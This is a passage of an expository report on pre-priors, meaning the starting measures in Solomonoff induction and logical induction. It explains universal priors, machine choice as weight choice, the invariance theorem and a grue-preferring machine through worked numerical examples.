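# Pre-priors in Solomonoff induction and logical induction: what fixes the starting measure over hypotheses, and whether it can be justified

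## What a pre-prior is, and the background needed

In Bayesian reasoning, a reasoner assigns a probability to each possible explanation of what it sees and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the formula for the revision but not the starting probabilities, which statisticians call the prior. In several formal theories of ideal reasoning, the theorist starts with a measure (for now, an assignment of weights) on computer programs, logical sentences or betting strategies, and a fixed procedure turns that measure into a prior. The starting measure is called the pre-prior. It determines which program, sentence or strategy counts first and how much each one counts.

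### Bayes' rule and what it leaves open

Suppose Ann picks up a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. Those two possibilities make up her hypothesis class, the set of explanations she is willing to consider. She gives each a prior probability of 1/2. She tosses the coin three times and sees three heads. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true: 1 for the two-headed coin, and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 for the fair one. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total:

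P(two-headed, given three heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 8/9

The result, about 89%, is her posterior probability. Bob watches the same tosses, but he thinks trick coins are rare and started at 1/100, so his posterior is about 7.5%. Both did the arithmetic correctly. After ten heads in a row, Ann is at 99.9% and Bob at 91%, so the data have brought their probabilities much closer. Carol, who gave the two-headed coin a prior of exactly zero, stays at zero no matter how many heads she sees, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

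Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes the establishment view among Bayesian philosophers to be that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and revision by Bayes' rule, but doesn't constrain the prior. On this view, the prior holds a reasoner's inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify in any absolute sense. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare the prior to the axioms of a mathematical theory, Bayes' rule to modus ponens (the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B"), and posteriors to theorems. They also compare the prior of Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a universal method of induction in 1964, to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the one set of axioms in which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. This last comparison is much more contentious than the others, because Bayesians agree far less than mathematicians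 do on where to start.

### Hypotheses as measures

The theories need a setting more general than coins, usually a sequence of bits. The reasoner sees zeros and ones arrive one at a time and assigns a probability to the next. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that one can recast any problem of inductive inference as predicting a sequence.

A hypothesis in this setting is a probability measure μ, which assigns each finite binary string x the probability μ(x) that the data begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any string is the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions, so μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). For example, the hypothesis that the data come from a fair coin is the uniform measure, which gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ. If 1 stands for heads, the hypothesis of a two-headed coin gives probability 1 to every string of ones and 0 to any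 string containing a zero.

Given a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, …, the reasoner picks a positive mixture weight w(i) for each, with a total no greater than 1, and adds them up:

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + …

After x, the mixture gives probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) that the next bit is 1. For Ann after three heads, this is (17/32)/(9/16) = 17/18. Weighting each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior gives the same number, 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. The mixture is therefore a prior over data that expresses the same beliefs as the weights, which are a prior over explanations.

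### Why the starting weights cannot all be equal

A reasoner who wants to avoid Carol's trouble has to give every serious possibility a probability above zero, and that soon requires an infinite list of hypotheses. The hypotheses on an infinite list can't all have equal probability, so this reasoner can't follow Ann, whose choice of 1/2 each looks neutral.

*Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha, 2004) explains the reason with a lottery made famous by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti. The lottery has one ticket for each positive integer, and pₙ is the probability that ticket n wins. A fair lottery requires pₙ = pₘ for all n and m. Countable additivity, a standard axiom of probability theory, requires p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = 1, because some ticket is sure to win. No numbers meet both conditions, since the sum is 0 if every ticket has probability 0 and grows without limit if every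 ticket has the same positive probability. For example, if each ticket has a one in a million chance, the probabilities of the first million tickets already add up to 1, with infinitely many tickets still to count.

De Finetti kept the lottery fair by giving up countable additivity. He let each ticket have probability 0 while the whole lottery has probability 1, and he thought it strange that a merely formal axiom should force people to put nearly all their probability on some finite set of tickets. But someone who treats zero as the fair betting odds on each ticket is certain to lose a dollar to an opponent who bets a dollar on every one. De Finetti could answer that nobody is obliged to accept infinitely many bets at once. A puzzle from the mathematician Lester Dubins, which Howson (2024) discusses in *Beyond finite additivity*, is harder to answer. A screen is about to show a positive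 integer. Under hypothesis A, the integer is drawn from de Finetti's lottery; under hypothesis B, each number n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. Whatever number appears, it had probability zero under A and positive probability under B, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 1. The reasoner knows this in advance, yet still gives B a probability of 1/2. De Finetti thought people would get used to such surprises. Howson thinks the position is inconsistent, and he defends a rule weaker than countable additivity that still rules out the lottery.

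The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* (2025) describes one way to keep the lottery fair, by giving every ticket the same infinitesimal probability, a quantity above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Bartha proposes instead that we can regard two tickets as equally likely without giving either a probability. Both proposals preserve fairness, but neither provides the real-valued weights summing to 1 or less that a mixture like ξ needs.

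So the weights have to shrink toward zero along the list. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten hypotheses hold 99.9% of the total. A hypothesis in first place starts at one half, but the same hypothesis in twentieth place would start at about one in a million. Other sequences shrink more slowly, but the hypotheses near the front still get most of the weight, and which ones those are depends on how someone drew up the list.

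Uniform distributions do exist over finite sets and, as Bartha notes, over the real numbers between 0 and 1. They also exist over infinite strings of bits, since tossing a fair coin forever favours no string over any other. Each individual string has probability zero, as in de Finetti's lottery, but this causes no contradiction here because countable additivity applies only to collections that can be listed, and there are too many infinite strings to list. Solomonoff's construction depends on this difference. It starts with a uniform measure on infinite strings and uses a computer to turn it into uneven weights on programs.

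### Machines and programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape to read from and write on. Under the Church-Turing thesis, which is usually assumed, every step-by-step calculation has a Turing machine that can carry it out. Each machine has a finite description, so one can list them all. The lottery problem therefore applies when hypotheses are Turing machines, because the list is infinite and the weights on it cannot all be equal.

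A universal machine can run every other machine's programs once it has read a finite prefix describing that machine. A laptop is a fair approximation, since it can run programs in an unfamiliar language after its owner installs an interpreter. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode the descriptions.

The length of a program is the number of bits in it, and if a fair coin supplies those bits, the length determines the program's probability. The chance that the first ten bits spell out one particular ten-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves it. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A procedure that takes ten bits on one universal machine might take 500 on another that first needs a 490-bit prefix, which would shrink its probability by a factor of 2⁴⁹⁰.

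### Three places where a pre-prior enters

In Solomonoff induction, the universal prior gives the probability that a universal machine, fed bits from fair coin flips, produces output that begins with the observed data. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, describes it as the machine's transformation of the uniform measure on infinite strings. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it in two stages, in which a hypothesis is drawn at random and data are then drawn from that hypothesis. The pre-prior is the measure on programs that the coin and the machine jointly determine. Everyone can use the same fair coin, so the remaining choice is which machine to use.

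The second case concerns uncertainty about logic and mathematics, where beliefs are about theories, which are sets of sentences in a formal language. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) builds a prior over theories from a process that generates sentences at random, under constraints that keep the result logically coherent. The process rejects any sentence that contradicts an earlier one. The pre-prior is the distribution from which the process draws sentences. Like the order of the hypotheses above, it matters because something has to come first.

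*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) also deals with logical sentences, but uses a different method. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including unsettled conjectures, and refines these probabilities over time. It treats them as prices and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trader (a strategy for buying and selling shares in sentences) can exploit them. There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm has to give them unequal starting weights, and those weights are the pre-prior.

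The parallel is limited because a trader, unlike a program in Solomonoff's construction, need not be a candidate explanation of anything. A program's weight works as a degree of belief in its explanation of the data, while a trader's weight determines how strongly its bets affect the early prices. A trader can be useful for correcting one narrow kind of error even if it bets on almost no other sentences.

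### The word and its neighbours

The term "pre-prior" has no settled use here. Writers on Solomonoff induction usually refer to the choice of reference machine or the choice of weights. Sterkenburg treats these as the same choice, because every universal machine corresponds to some computable set of weights and vice versa. He calls the resulting difficulty the problem of variance.

The established use of "pre-prior" comes from the economist Robin Hanson and differs from the use in this report. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson defines a pre-prior as an agent's probabilities over events and over which priors it and other agents might have been given. For instance, someone might think that she had an even chance of inheriting her mother's optimism or her father's pessimism, and that her brother independently had the same chances. Hanson uses pre-priors to argue that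 people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. In this report, a pre-prior is a component of a construction, such as a universal machine or a set of trader weights, and a theorist can pick one without any view about where anyone's beliefs came from. We call the other sense "Hanson's pre-prior" to avoid confusion.

Two related terms are "hyperprior" and "ur-prior". A hyperprior is a probability distribution over priors. If Dan cannot decide between Ann's 1/2 and Bob's 1/100, he can give each a weight of one half and average them to 0.255, which is an ordinary prior again. An ur-prior is most commonly understood as the credences (degrees of belief) a reasoner should have before any evidence. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* lists rival readings, including a person's standards for weighing evidence.

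The universal prior is a natural candidate for an ur-prior, and the pre-prior is what one would use to build it. Adding a hyperprior does little to settle where to start. Bartha argues that, in the case of the lottery, weighting the possible distributions instead of the tickets only moves the dispute, because anyone who rejected the appeal to symmetry among tickets will also reject it among distributions.

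Two questions remain about any pre-prior. The first is how much it matters. Ten tosses nearly closed the gap between Ann and Bob, but whether enough data, or enough proofs in the logical case, will always do so, and how long it takes, depends on the theory and on how far apart the starting points were. The second is whether any particular choice can be defended as more than arbitrary. Rathmanner and Hutter are optimistic, and hold that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg replies that the theory's central guarantee covers every universal machine equally, so an argument for one machine over the rest has to come from outside the theory, and he suspects that such arguments are really arguments for particular inductive assumptions.

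## How a measure on programs becomes the universal prior

Solomonoff set out the basic ideas of his theory in a November 1960 report, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, and developed them in a two-part paper in 1964. He wanted a prior probability for every possible sequence of symbols. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher he had studied with in Chicago, had already proposed such priors, but Solomonoff thought they depended too much on the language used to describe the universe. He used the programs of a universal computer instead, and believed this solved the problem. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Sterkenburg calls that belief overly optimistic, because someone still has to turn the world into a string of discrete symbols before the computer can predict anything. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the construction rigorous around 1970.

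### From coin flips to a probability

Levin's version uses a monotone machine, which is a Turing machine with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape, and a work tape for its calculations. It can't go back over its output, so further input can lengthen the output but never change what is already there. For example, if the input 101 makes the machine print 0011, then 1010 makes it print either 0011 or something longer that starts with 0011.

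Now put an endless stream of fair coin flips on the input tape. What is the probability that the output begins with some string x? Call a finite input p a program for x if it makes the machine print x, perhaps with more bits after it. The flips begin with p with probability 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Simply adding these numbers over all programs would count some streams twice. If 101 is a program for x, then so is 1010, but every stream that begins with 1010 also begins with 101. The sum therefore runs only over minimal programs, which are those that don't have a shorter program for x as their beginning. For a machine T, this gives

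λ_T(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p for x.

If T is a universal machine U, then λ_U is the universal prior, which most writers call M. As Solomonoff intended, a string has a high probability under M if it has a short program or a great many longer ones.

### A machine with three codewords

Nobody can calculate M by hand, but a much smaller machine shows how the calculation goes. Suppose a machine recognises three codewords at the start of its input:

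| Codeword | What the machine prints | Probability of the codeword |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… forever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 010101… forever | 1/4 |
| 11 | a copy of the rest of the input | 1/4 |

The rest of the input consists of coin flips, so the codeword 11 produces a sequence of fair coin flips. This machine isn't universal because it can only do these three things.

Suppose the data so far are 00. The minimal programs for 00 are the single bit 0, with probability 1/2, and 1100, with probability 1/16. The codeword 10 contributes nothing, because its output starts with 01. So λ_T(00) = 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. For the string 000, the minimal programs are 0 and 11000, so λ_T(000) = 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore λ_T(000)/λ_T(00) = (17/32)/(9/16) = 17/18, or about 94%.

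Treating the three sources as hypotheses with prior weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives the same answer. After 00, the all-zeros source has weight 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, the alternating source has weight 0, and the fair coin has weight 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Dividing by the total, 9/16, gives posteriors of 8/9 for all zeros and 1/9 for the coin. Ann had the same posteriors after her three heads, and they lead to the same prediction of 17/18.

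The weights came only from the codewords. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use the same three codewords for the contents of a box, with 0 for a carrot, 10 for an apple and 11 for an orange. The first bit separates vegetables from fruit, and the carrot gets 1/2 because it is the only vegetable. With a three-letter alphabet and one letter for each object, all three would get 1/3. For the bit sources, equal weights would lower the prediction after 00 from 17/18 to 9/10. Giving the short codeword to the fair coin would lower it to 5/6.

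The only condition on the codewords is that none may be the beginning of another, since otherwise the machine couldn't tell where a codeword ended. By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities of any such set of codewords add up to at most 1, so they can always serve as mixture weights.

### When a machine stops printing

The machine above prints forever whatever the coin flips are, but many machines don't. Suppose that after reading the codeword 11, the machine prints a single 0 and then runs forever without printing again. All three codewords now produce output that begins with 0, so λ_T(0) = 1. But λ_T(00) = 1/2 and λ_T(01) = 1/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the machine never prints a second bit.

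This λ_T isn't a probability measure, because the probabilities of 00 and 01 no longer add up to the probability of 0. It is a semimeasure, which only has to satisfy two inequalities:

ν(empty string) ≤ 1, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x.

In general, λ_T(x) can also only be approximated. We can run all inputs in parallel, giving each more and more steps, and add 2^−ℓ(p) to a running total whenever a new minimal program p prints x. The total never falls and approaches λ_T(x), but in general we can't know how close it is, because an input that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print x later. A function is lower semicomputable (semicomputable, for short) if some program produces rising approximations of this kind, with no guarantee about the remaining error.

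We accept these two awkward notions because no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Computable measures would be more natural to use, since they lose no probability and a program can calculate their values to any precision. But suppose a program did list them as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, .... Then we could build a sequence one bit at a time, choosing as the i-th bit one to which μᵢ gives a probability of no more than about one half. This procedure is computable, so the measure that gives the resulting sequence probability 1 is computable too. But it differs from every μᵢ on the i-th bit, so it was missing from the list.

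The argument fails for machines that may stall, because whoever tries to build the sequence may wait forever for a value. A program can list all monotone machines just by listing their finite descriptions. Each of them turns coin flips into a semicomputable semimeasure, and Levin proved that every semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. His proof works by handing out input strings. Whenever the approximation to ν(x) rises above the probability of the inputs that already lead to x, the builder assigns some unused inputs to x to make up the shortfall. (As Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, point out, the match excludes the empty string, to which every machine gives probability 1.)

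According to Sterkenburg, the main reason for the whole apparatus is that the class of semicomputable semimeasures has a member that dominates all the others, while the class of computable measures does not. But semimeasures are harder to interpret as hypotheses. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* treats the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends at that point. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that any prediction problem can be encoded as a binary sequence, because the sequence could then encode the end of the universe too. He regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, which fits the argument above, since it did not rely on the idea that data might run out.

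### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

A universal machine works like the small machine, but with all the monotone machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on in place of the three sources. Its input starts with a codeword that describes some machine Tᵢ, and Tᵢ receives the rest. In one encoding that Lang describes, the codeword for a machine with a five-bit description starts with 1110, where the three ones show that the description's length takes up three bits and the zero marks where the ones end. Next come the length in binary, 101, and the description itself. The codeword is twelve bits long, so this machine gets weight 2⁻¹², or 1/4096.

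Every program for U therefore splits into a codeword and a remainder. If cᵢ is the length of the codeword for Tᵢ, a program with remainder p has probability 2^−cᵢ × 2^−ℓ(p). Grouping the programs by codeword gives

M(x) = 2^−c₁ λ_T₁(x) + 2^−c₂ λ_T₂(x) + 2^−c₃ λ_T₃(x) + …

This is a mixture like ξ, with weights w(i) = 2^−cᵢ, over all the semicomputable semimeasures. No term is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term. M therefore dominates every hypothesis, meaning that M(x) is at least 2^−cᵢ times the value hypothesis i assigns to x. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states this factor as 2^−K(ρ) for a hypothesis ρ, where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a universal machine whose programs mark their own end. The proof that M's predictions converge to the truth uses only the dominance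 property of M.

Wood and colleagues proved the converse, that every mixture of all the semicomputable semimeasures with positive semicomputable weights is the universal prior of some universal machine. Earlier authors knew only that the two kinds of prior agree up to constant factors. The proof turns weights back into codewords. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8 gets one codeword of two bits and one of three bits, which the machine treats alike. If the weight is only semicomputable, the machine adds codewords as the approximation rises. Sterkenburg noticed that the original proof doesn't quite show that the new machine can run every other machine, and he supplied a fix.

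He also strengthened the result by showing that every universal prior can be obtained from a single standard list of hypotheses, fixed in advance, by varying the weights. The weights can always be chosen to be computable and to add up to exactly 1, with any leftover weight going to an empty hypothesis that gives every string probability zero. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing weights on that list, although it may look more like an engineering decision than an opinion about which hypotheses are likely. Anyone who claims that a particular machine is neutral is also claiming that the weights it produces are neutral.

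### Replacing the fair coin

The other ingredient of the pre-prior is the fair coin. If the input bits come from a biased coin that gives 0 two thirds of the time, the small machine's codewords 0, 10 and 11 have probabilities 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. The hypotheses change too, because a machine that copies its input after 11 now outputs biased coin flips instead of fair ones.

But a different machine can undo the bias. It reads the flips in pairs, turning 01 into 0 and 10 into 1 and discarding 00 and 11. The pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 2/9, so the resulting bits are fair. If the machine then treats these bits as the small machine treated its input, the original prior returns, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

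Sterkenburg proved that feeding all the universal machines bits from any continuous computable measure on infinite input strings yields exactly the same class of universal priors as feeding them fair coin flips. A measure is continuous if it gives no single infinite string positive probability. Continuity matters because a source that always emits 0000… would make each machine print the same output every time. The source must also give positive probability to every codeword of the machine, or some hypotheses would start at probability zero and stay there, as the two-headed coin did for Carol.

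The hard part of the proof is the problem with the codeword 11. After the machine reads a codeword, the remaining bits follow the input measure conditional on that codeword, so each Tᵢ may produce a different hypothesis than it would from fair flips. Some hypotheses might then disappear from the mixture. Sterkenburg rules this out with Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory. By this theorem, every semicomputable semimeasure has at least one codeword whose machine produces it from the bits that follow.

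The theorem concerns the class of universal priors as a whole. Changing the coin while keeping the same machine usually changes the prior. But if every compatible machine remains available, changing the coin does not add or remove any universal priors. This is a difficulty for arguments that rest on the coin being fair, including some of the arguments from simplicity. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg collects the results into a representation theorem: fair flips with a universal machine, bits from another continuous source with a compatible universal machine, and weights on a standard list of hypotheses all define the same class of priors.

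### A dominant prior outside the class

Dominance is enough for convergence, but not every dominant semicomputable semimeasure is a universal prior. Wood and colleagues found a simple counterexample, which works because a universal prior loses some probability after every string.

To see why, take any program that makes U print x, possibly followed by more bits, and let n be the length of x. A longer program can make U run the first one but stop after printing n bits. The extra instructions take a fixed number of bits, plus K(n) bits to specify n. Summing over all the programs for x shows that the inputs that print x and nothing more have at least a fraction c × 2^−K(n) of the probability M(x), where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on x, and none of that probability is included in M(x0) or M(x1).

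Any dominant semicomputable semimeasure δ can be changed into one that is still dominant and semicomputable but is not a universal prior. The new semimeasure gives the empty string probability 1, the strings 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, and every longer string half of what δ gave it. It is still semicomputable, and it is still dominant because it is at least half of δ on every string. But the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so no probability is lost before the first bit, as some always is in a universal prior.

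By Levin's result, the example comes from some monotone machine fed with coin flips, but not from a universal one. Sterkenburg showed that non-universal machines can produce every semicomputable semimeasure, including all the universal priors. A universal machine is therefore convenient for obtaining dominance, but not necessary. Wood and colleagues left open whether the additional properties of universal priors help with prediction.

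### Two ways to weight a hypothesis

The mixture formula gives weights to machines, but different machines can represent the same hypothesis, just as quicksort and bubblesort are different programs that return the same sorted list. Lang distinguishes two ways of weighting the hypothesis itself. The first, which he calls the a priori prior, adds up the probabilities of all the codewords that lead to the hypothesis. This sum is the probability that random input starts with some description of it. The second, more common way is to number the hypotheses and give hypothesis i the weight 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the length of the shortest description of i.

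Weighting hypotheses by their shortest descriptions can give very different results from weighting them by their probability of being sampled. Suppose hypothesis A has a single description, which is 10 bits long, while hypothesis B has 4,096 descriptions of 20 bits and none shorter. Going by shortest descriptions, A has about a thousand times the weight of B. Going by the probability of being sampled, B has weight 4,096 × 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁻⁸, four times the weight of A.

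For finite strings this can't happen on a large scale. By the coding theorem, a string with many long programs also has a short one, and the two measures agree up to a constant factor. The proof depends on running programs and noting which of them print the string. Lang doubts that the proof carries over to hypotheses, because no algorithm can check in general whether two programs behave alike on infinitely many inputs. For the same reason, he thinks the sampled weights are probably not even semicomputable, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

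Lang gives advantages of both. The weights 2^−K(i) are semicomputable, change by at most a constant factor when one switches the machine that defines K, and give the best error bound among semicomputable weights, up to an additive constant. The sampled weights can change by more than a constant factor when the machine changes, by an argument Lang credits to Cole Wyeth. For example, suppose the new machine requires every codeword twice in a row. A hypothesis with a single codeword of 10 bits falls from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, while one with a single codeword of 100 bits falls from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰, so no constant factor covers all hypotheses. However, the sampled weights follow directly from the construction and reproduce M exactly, without a second machine to define K. The weights 2^−K(i) reproduce M only up to a constant factor, as would any other positive semicomputable weights, so Lang finds the choice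 of 2^−K(i) arbitrary.

Sterkenburg's results also cast doubt on the claim that the weights 2^−K(i) are optimal. Marcus Hutter had argued that they are the best choice because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other semicomputable weights. But the list of hypotheses includes the mixture of its own members with weights 2^−K(i). Sterkenburg takes the weight a universal prior gives this mixture and distributes it over the mixture's members. This leaves the prior over data unchanged, and the new weights have the property Hutter wanted. Since this works for every universal prior, Sterkenburg calls the optimality meaningless.

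Such rearrangements led to a dispute in the comments on Lang's post, where one commenter asked how two priors could differ in any relevant sense if they sum to the same M. Lang answered with an example, given here with specific sources. Source ν₀ prints only zeros, ν₁ prints only ones, and ν tosses a fair coin once to decide which of them to imitate. One reasoner gives ν₀ and ν₁ a weight of 1/2 each, and another gives all three sources 1/3. The two reasoners assign the same probability to every string, so after a first 0 both are certain that only zeros will follow. But the first reasoner is now certain of ν₀, while the second gives it 2/3 and leaves 1/3 on ν.

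The commenter thought that fixing M settled the real choice and that the rest was notation. Lang first replied that the difference could be practical, since someone who puts all the weight on ν can never shift it. The commenter pointed out that ν's predictions still change with the data, because after a 0 it too predicts only zeros. Lang then withdrew the word "practical", but he still sees a difference between believing that the world tossed a coin at the start and being unsure which of two worlds one is in. He also notes that the provable error bound depends on the weights, even though the actual error doesn't.

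The commenter is right about prediction, because every way of dividing M into hypotheses gives the same string probabilities and therefore the same forecasts. But the universal prior does not fix a single probability for a given law of nature. That probability depends on how one divides M, and no data could favour one division over another with the same M. Wyeth suggested removing some of the ambiguity with a list that contains each hypothesis exactly once. Such lists exist for computable functions that may be undefined on some inputs, but he described their existence for semimeasures as an unverified guess.

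The division does matter to anyone who uses the posterior weights for something other than prediction. Another commenter gave the example of some variants of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff induction. These variants use the posterior weights directly, so two agents with the same M could act differently. The commenter thought this was arguably a defect of those variants.

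## What changes when the universal machine changes

The machine with three codewords gave the codeword 0 to the all-zeros source, 10 to the alternating source and 11 to the fair coin. Suppose we recode it so that the fair coin gets 0, the all-zeros source gets 10 and the alternating source gets 11. The three sources are unchanged, but the coin now has weight 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

This lowers the probability of another 0 after 00 from 17/18 to 5/6. After eight zeros, the all-zeros hypothesis still has weight 1/4, while the coin's weight has fallen to 1/2 × 1/256 = 1/512. Their posterior probabilities are 128/129 and 1/129, so the next bit is 0 with probability 128/129 × 1 + 1/129 × 1/2 = 257/258.

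| Data so far | Probability that the next bit is 0, original code | Same, recoded |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 17/18 (94.4%) | 5/6 (83.3%) |
| 00000000 | 1025/1026 (99.9%) | 257/258 (99.6%) |

Six more zeros have reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 0.3. But the recoded machine still gives a 1 about four times the probability the original does (1/258 against 1/1026), and this ratio approaches four as the run of zeros grows. The machines also always assign different probabilities to the whole string. For a long run of zeros, its probability stays near 1/2 under the original code and near 1/4 under the new one.

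Universal machines encode infinitely many hypotheses instead of three, and two such machines can differ by much more than a swap of short codewords. The invariance theorem bounds how much they can differ.

### The invariance theorem and the regret bound

Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can run every other machine, there is a finite prefix z that makes U imitate V: for every input p, U prints on zp exactly what V prints on p. Let c be the length of z, and let d be the length of a prefix that makes V imitate U. The theorem has two parts, which hold for every string x:

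- The shortest program for x on U is at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x on V.
- λ_U(x) ≥ 2^−c λ_V(x).

Both also hold with U and V exchanged and d in place of c.

The first part is true because if p is the shortest program for x on V, then zp is a program for x on U. For the second part, if U reads fair coin flips, they begin with z with probability 2^−c. In that case the remaining flips are still fair and U processes them as V would, so it prints x with probability λ_V(x). Any other inputs that make U print x can only add to the total probability.

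The two universal priors therefore differ by at most a fixed factor on every string, however long. We can measure how this affects prediction using log loss. If a predictor gives probability q to the bit that then appears, its log loss is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 for a forecast of 100%, 1 for a forecast of 50% and 10 for a forecast of 1/1024. The losses on a string x add up to −log₂ of the product of the forecasts, and that product is the probability the predictor gave to x. So a mixture ξ has a total loss of −log₂ ξ(x).

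The regret of ξ relative to hypothesis i is its total loss minus the total loss of someone who always predicts with μᵢ:

regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μᵢ(x) = log₂ (μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)).

By dominance, ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x), so the regret is at most −log₂ w(i). (If μᵢ gives x probability zero, its loss is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) On the small machine, for example, the all-zeros hypothesis has a loss of 0 after eight zeros. The loss of ξ is 0.997 bits with the original code, just under the bound of 1, and 1.989 bits with the new code, just under the bound of 2.

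Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, calls this property optimality. It requires no assumption about where the data come from, and the proof also works for semimeasures. The bound is strong because it doesn't grow with the length of the data. By comparison, someone who always forecasts 50% loses another bit every round.

The invariance theorem gives a weak guarantee when its constant is large. Suppose the shortest codeword for some hypothesis has 10 bits on Ann's universal machine and 110 bits on Bob's. By the theorem, this can only happen if Bob's machine needs a prefix of at least 100 bits to simulate Ann's. Ann's regret is then guaranteed to be at most 10 bits, and Bob's at most 110 bits. If the hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, these bounds also limit the number of mistakes, because giving the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least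 one bit of regret. Ann can therefore make at most 10 such mistakes, and Bob at most 110.

The choice of machine also affects how soon Ann and Bob come to believe the hypothesis. Suppose the only serious rival is a fair coin, with weight 1/4 on both machines. Each correctly predicted bit doubles the odds of the hypothesis against the coin, so Ann reaches even odds after 8 bits and Bob after 108. After 50 bits, Ann favours the hypothesis by 2⁴² (more than four trillion) to one, while Bob favours the coin by 2⁵⁸ to one.

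The hundred-bit difference between the two codewords is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Spread over a million predictions, it comes to one ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction. Whether the constant is negligible therefore depends on how much data there is, and the theorem puts no limit on how large the constant can be.

### A machine that prefers grue

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle about which patterns to project into the future. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for the next emerald.

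Let 0 stand for green and 1 for blue, and suppose that people have observed ten emeralds, all green. The green hypothesis predicts zeros forever, and the grue hypothesis predicts ten zeros followed by ones. One might hope that simplicity favours green. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever, while its program for ten zeros followed by ones has six lines and needs a counter.

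But this comparison depends on which operations Python treats as basic. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" universal machine, the string that changes from zeros to ones is simpler. We can build such a machine, G, by taking an ordinary universal machine U and inverting every output bit after the tenth. G is still universal because it can run any machine T by using U's codeword for a machine that prints T's output with those later bits inverted, so the two inversions cancel. Every program that prints zeros forever on U prints ten zeros followed by ones on G, and vice versa. The shortest programs for the two sequences therefore trade places, and after ten zeros, G gives a 1 the same probability that U gives a 0.

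More evidence of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose a small machine gives weight 1/2 to the grue hypothesis, 1/4 to all zeros and 1/4 to a fair coin. After ten zeros the coin has almost no weight, but grue is still twice as probable as all zeros, because both gave each of the ten bits probability 1. The machine therefore predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability about two thirds. If the starting weights of grue and all zeros were swapped, that probability would be about one third.

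An eleventh zero refutes this grue hypothesis, but others put the change after the eleventh bit, after the thousandth, and so on. On any single machine, the weights of these hypotheses add to at most 1, so only finitely many of them can outweigh the all-zeros hypothesis. Here the lottery problem favours ordinary induction. If the data are all zeros, the regret bound limits how often the predictor can give the next zero a probability of 1/2 or less. It does not set a run length after which the predictor is reliable on every machine, because for any run length there is a universal machine on which the predictor gives the change a high probability at the next bit.

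### In what sense universal priors converge

Proponents of Solomonoff induction usually reply that these differences disappear with enough data, which Neth calls the convergence reply. The differences do disappear with probability one when the data come from a computable source, but they can persist on some sequences. Even convergence on every sequence would not guarantee that two machines agree by any given time.

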